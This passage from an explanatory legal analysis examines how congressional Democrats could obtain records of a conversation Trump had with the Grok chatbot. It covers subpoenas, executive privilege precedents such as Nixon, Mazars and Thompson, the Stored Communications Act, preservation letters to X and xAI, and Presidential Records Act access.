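NPR named Musk as a possible target for the Democrats, along with Epstein, the Iran war and Trump's business interests. Talking Points Memo's *Democrats Have Big Plans for Elon Musk*, summarizing a Politico report from October, gave three reasons: his government contracts, his part in pressuring Ukraine and, above all, DOGE. The December meeting was not among them. But an inquiry into his contracts could easily lead to Grok, and one into the Iran war could lead to the military's use of AI. The greater risk for Raskin and Garcia is that their question is overlooked amid bigger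 investigations.

### A subpoena to the White House

Congress's most direct route is to subpoena the December conversation and any notes about it. Trump would almost certainly claim executive privilege, which is strongest for a president's own communications about his decisions.

Whether a president must hand over recorded conversations depends heavily on who requests them, as two 1974 rulings show. In *United States v. Nixon*, the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand over tapes that prosecutors needed for a criminal trial. But the federal appeals court in Washington refused to enforce a Senate committee's subpoena for recordings of five conversations, because the committee had not shown that they were "demonstrably critical" to its work. A House committee would have to explain why it needs Trump's exact words to write a law, which is harder than showing that the public is interested in them.

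It is unclear whether executive privilege covers what a president types into a chatbot. A committee could argue that Trump gave up confidentiality by asking the question in front of Musk and sending it to a private company. The White House could answer that presidents often take advice from outsiders. In 2019 it told Corey Lewandowski, a former Trump campaign manager who had never worked in the White House, not to discuss most of his conversations with Trump when he testified to the Judiciary Committee.

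If the White House refused to comply, the House could vote to hold an official in contempt and ask the Justice Department to prosecute. A grand jury indicted Trump's former adviser Stephen Bannon in 2021 for defying a congressional subpoena, but Joe Biden was president then. The department has long held that it does not prosecute officials who follow a president's claim of privilege, and it is very unlikely to change that position under Trump.

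The House could also sue, but that takes a long time. The Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office. If a lawsuit over Grok started in January 2027 and took equally long, it would last until March 2029. House subpoenas expire with the Congress that issued them, and the next Congress ends in January 2029, so the White House could win by delaying even if its legal arguments were weak.

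### Testimony from people in the room

Even without a transcript, witnesses who had forgotten Grok's exact wording might still be able to tell Congress who typed the prompts, whose account it was, and whether Trump asked a follow-up question about the raid.

The committee would first have to identify the official who spoke to TIME, or others who were there. If those people still work closely with Trump, the White House would probably claim that they do not have to appear before the committee at all. Administrations of both parties have made this claim for close presidential advisers. Judge Bates, who later ordered White House staff to obey the Presidential Records Act, rejected it in 2008 in a case about Harriet Miers, George W. Bush's former counsel. Miers still did not testify until 2009, two years after she was subpoenaed, under an agreement reached after Bush left office.

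Hearing from a willing witness would be much easier. The official has already described the meeting to a reporter, and the White House has less control over people who have left the government. The White House could threaten legal action or ask a court to stop them from talking, but either would draw attention to the story.

Musk is the only witness whose name is public. He held no government job in December 2025, so the claim that close advisers don't have to appear would be weak in his case. Trump could still claim privilege over parts of their conversation, as he did with Lewandowski. If Musk refused to answer, the Senate would have an advantage over the House because a 1978 law specifically allows the Senate to ask a court to enforce its subpoenas. The law covers private citizens and companies but not federal officials acting in their official capacity.

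### A subpoena to xAI or Musk

Semafor's *Democrats plan to investigate Trump through corporate America* reports that Democrats were already planning to investigate Trump partly through businesses that had courted his administration. This approach suits chatbot conversations, because the company that runs the chatbot may hold a better copy of them than the White House does.

Going to a company does not avoid the president's legal defenses, however. The subpoenas in *Trump v. Mazars* also went to companies: Trump's accounting firm and two banks. The Supreme Court ruled that the separation of powers still mattered, because the committees were seeking the president's information wherever it was stored. It told courts to consider at least four things, which would apply to Grok roughly as follows:

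- Whether Congress really needs the president's papers, or could get what it needs elsewhere. This is the committee's weakest point. White House policies and xAI's contracts would probably be enough for it to write a rule on saving chatbot conversations.
- Whether the subpoena is broader than necessary. A request for the exchange about Maduro would do better than one for hours of questions about Trump's legacy.
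- Whether Congress has given detailed evidence of a legislative purpose. A bill to add chatbots to the Presidential Records Act would help a lot, since the Oversight Committee is responsible for public records.
- How much the subpoena would burden the president. Searching one account for one day would take little of Trump's time, but a rival branch would be reading his questions about a military operation.

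The Court also warned that Congress may not use the president as a "case study" for general legislation. That would be a good objection to a subpoena meant to inform a general law on chatbots, but not to one meant to inform a law on presidential records, because that law regulates the president himself.

The financial records in *Mazars* were private, and Trump did not claim executive privilege over them. The question about Maduro was much closer to his official duties, so a committee might have to both meet the *Mazars* test and overcome a privilege claim. The House and Trump did not settle the *Mazars* dispute until September 2022, more than three years after the first subpoena.

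Privacy law could be another obstacle. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when companies that carry or store people's electronic communications may disclose the contents. It has no exception for a congressional subpoena, but it lets a company disclose a conversation if the user agrees.

Congress passed that law long before chatbots existed, and how far it covers them is unsettled. The best argument for covering Grok is that xAI processes text for its users, much as a cloud storage company does. But the law protects what a processing service holds only if the company may not look at it for other purposes. xAI's consumer terms let it use conversations for training and many other purposes, which weakens the protection. A business or government account, with stricter terms, would have a stronger claim to protection, so the privacy settings that should reassure the White House would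 also make it harder for Congress to get the conversation from xAI.

If the conversation is in Musk's account, the committee could avoid this problem by asking Musk for it. The Stored Communications Act restricts companies that provide a service, not a person who has a copy of his own conversation, so Musk could not use it to refuse. Trump could still go to court over privilege or the *Mazars* test. If the account is Trump's, he could withhold his consent.

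### The 2025 requests to X and Truth Social

Congress can obtain a conversation by subpoena only if someone has kept it. xAI may delete conversations under its own rules. Raskin and Garcia addressed their October 2026 letter only to Trump, and no one has reported that they asked xAI to preserve them.

A year earlier, Garcia had taken a different approach by asking social media companies to preserve administration officials' private messages and other data. In October 2025 NBC News reported that Trump had accidentally published on Truth Social a message meant privately for Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, pressing her to charge his enemies. On October 29 Garcia and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sent the request to Truth Social and X, according to *Congressman Suhas Subramanyam and Ranking Member Robert Garcia Investigate Trump Administration's* (2025), from Subramanyam's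 office.

The full letter to X, by Garcia and Subramanyam (2025), is much more detailed than the preservation demand in the Grok letter. It covers material from January 20, 2025, onward, including:

- private messages among officials, including Trump, and between them and foreign governments;
- all X accounts belonging to officials, including Trump;
- backups, server logs and metadata, which records details such as when someone sent a message.

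The Democrats also told X to suspend any automatic deletion that might destroy relevant material. They cited the House rule that lets the Oversight Committee investigate "any matter" at "any time." But that rule gives power to the committee, and they wrote without its Republican chairman, James Comer, who only received a copy. X could therefore reasonably have treated the letter as a request rather than an order.

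The request may have covered the Grok conversation by accident. It reached X about five weeks before December, and X users can talk to Grok through their accounts. If Trump used his own X account at the meeting, the conversation was arguably part of an account that Garcia and Subramanyam had asked the company to preserve. X could object that their investigation was about messages between people. If Trump used Musk's account or the separate Grok app, the request probably did not apply, since Musk had left the government.

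Raskin and Garcia could easily send a similar letter to xAI. It could name the December meeting and ask the company to suspend deletion for any account used there, without asking it to disclose anything. Once they become chairs, they can follow the letter with a subpoena.

### The National Archives after Trump leaves office

Section 2205 of the Presidential Records Act makes presidential records available to either house of Congress, or to a committee working within its jurisdiction, if it needs the information for its business and cannot get it elsewhere. Anyone with a legal right or privilege can still object.

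This route is of little use while Trump is in office, because he controls access to his records until his term ends on January 20, 2029.

The best precedent is *Trump v. Thompson*, the dispute over records from Trump's first term. Representative Bennie Thompson chaired the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol of January 6, 2021, and the case shows how quickly the process can move when the sitting president supports it:

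- August 25, 2021: The committee asked the Archives for White House records related to the attack.
- October 8: Biden declined to support a privilege claim over the first batch. Trump claimed privilege over some of those documents the same day.
- October 18: Trump sued to stop the Archives from releasing them.
- November 9: Judge Tanya Chutkan ruled for the committee.
- November 30: The appeals court heard more than three hours of argument, having paused the release.
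- December 9: The appeals court ruled against Trump.
- January 19, 2022: The Supreme Court refused to block the release, and the Archives began handing over the documents.

The dispute lasted less than five months. At the November hearing, the House's lawyer argued that courts should accept the sitting president's decision, according to Roll Call's *Appeals court weighs Trump's push to block Jan. 6 records*. Judge Patricia Millett told Trump's lawyer that a sitting president gets "extra points on the scoreboard" over a former one, but she did not go as far as the House's lawyer.

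Those points would favor Trump if a committee asked for the Grok conversation in 2027, because he would be the sitting president, he would control the records, and no successor could overrule his privilege claim. Congress could still cite the appeals court's conclusion that Trump would have lost even if he had still been president, because the committee's need for the records was so strong. But that committee was investigating an attack on Congress itself, and a judge is unlikely to see a question to a chatbot about how Venezuelans would feel as equally urgent.

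After January 2029, the outcome would depend largely on the next president. A Democrat might well release the conversations, as Biden released the January 6 records, while a Republican could support Trump's claim of privilege and leave Congress to fight both of them in court. Raskin and Garcia could make the request as committee chairs only if Democrats kept the House in 2028, because the Congress elected in November 2026 ends 17 days before Trump's term does.

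The Archives can also provide only what the White House transfers to it, so Congress cannot use section 2205 to obtain a conversation that nobody saved. If the courts strike down the whole Presidential Records Act, Congress will no longer be able to use section 2205 at all.

### Complaints of partisanship and the case for confidentiality

Republicans criticized the Democrats' plans well before the Grok letter. Comer dismissed their allegations about Trump as "a lot of smoke and mirrors and a lot of gamesmanship," according to Semafor's *Democrats weigh how harshly to go after firms courted by Trump*. Other House Republicans told voters that a Democratic majority would pursue grievances instead of making policy. Neither House Republicans nor the White House appears to have publicly argued in detail against the Grok inquiry itself.

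The charge of partisanship has some basis. Raskin and Garcia released their letter days before an election, and its insults about a "Hitler-friendly" chatbot were unnecessary for a records request. But Republicans have used the same methods. Cooke and colleagues note that House Republicans reportedly sent more than 500 requests for information before the 2022 midterms, while in the minority. In 2025 Comer's committee questioned Biden's former aides about whether they had made decisions for him, and Trump's White House waived executive privilege so they could testify. Raskin and Garcia are asking a similar question about Grok's influence on Trump's decisions.

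The better objection is that presidents need to think in private. In *United States v. Nixon*, the Supreme Court observed that people who expect the public to read their remarks may "temper candor with a concern for appearances." Trump's lawyers made a similar argument in *Trump v. Thompson*, adding that disclosure would give lawmakers a "new weapon" for harassing political rivals. Judge Millett took the concern about candor seriously, saying that if privilege ends when a president leaves office, "it won't be a real privilege at all" during the presidency.

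Part of this argument does not apply to a chatbot, because Grok will not soften its advice for fear of embarrassment or losing its job. But the president might stop asking questions that would look bad later. A president should be able to ask what would happen if he did something foolish, but a hostile committee could present that question as a plan. Trump could have asked about Maduro out of idle curiosity, even though he ordered Maduro's capture a few weeks later.

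A privileged conversation is still a record, so confidentiality is a poor reason not to save it, though it is a good reason to limit who reads it and when. In the letter they posted, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) insist that the White House keep the conversation, which it could do without showing it to anyone.
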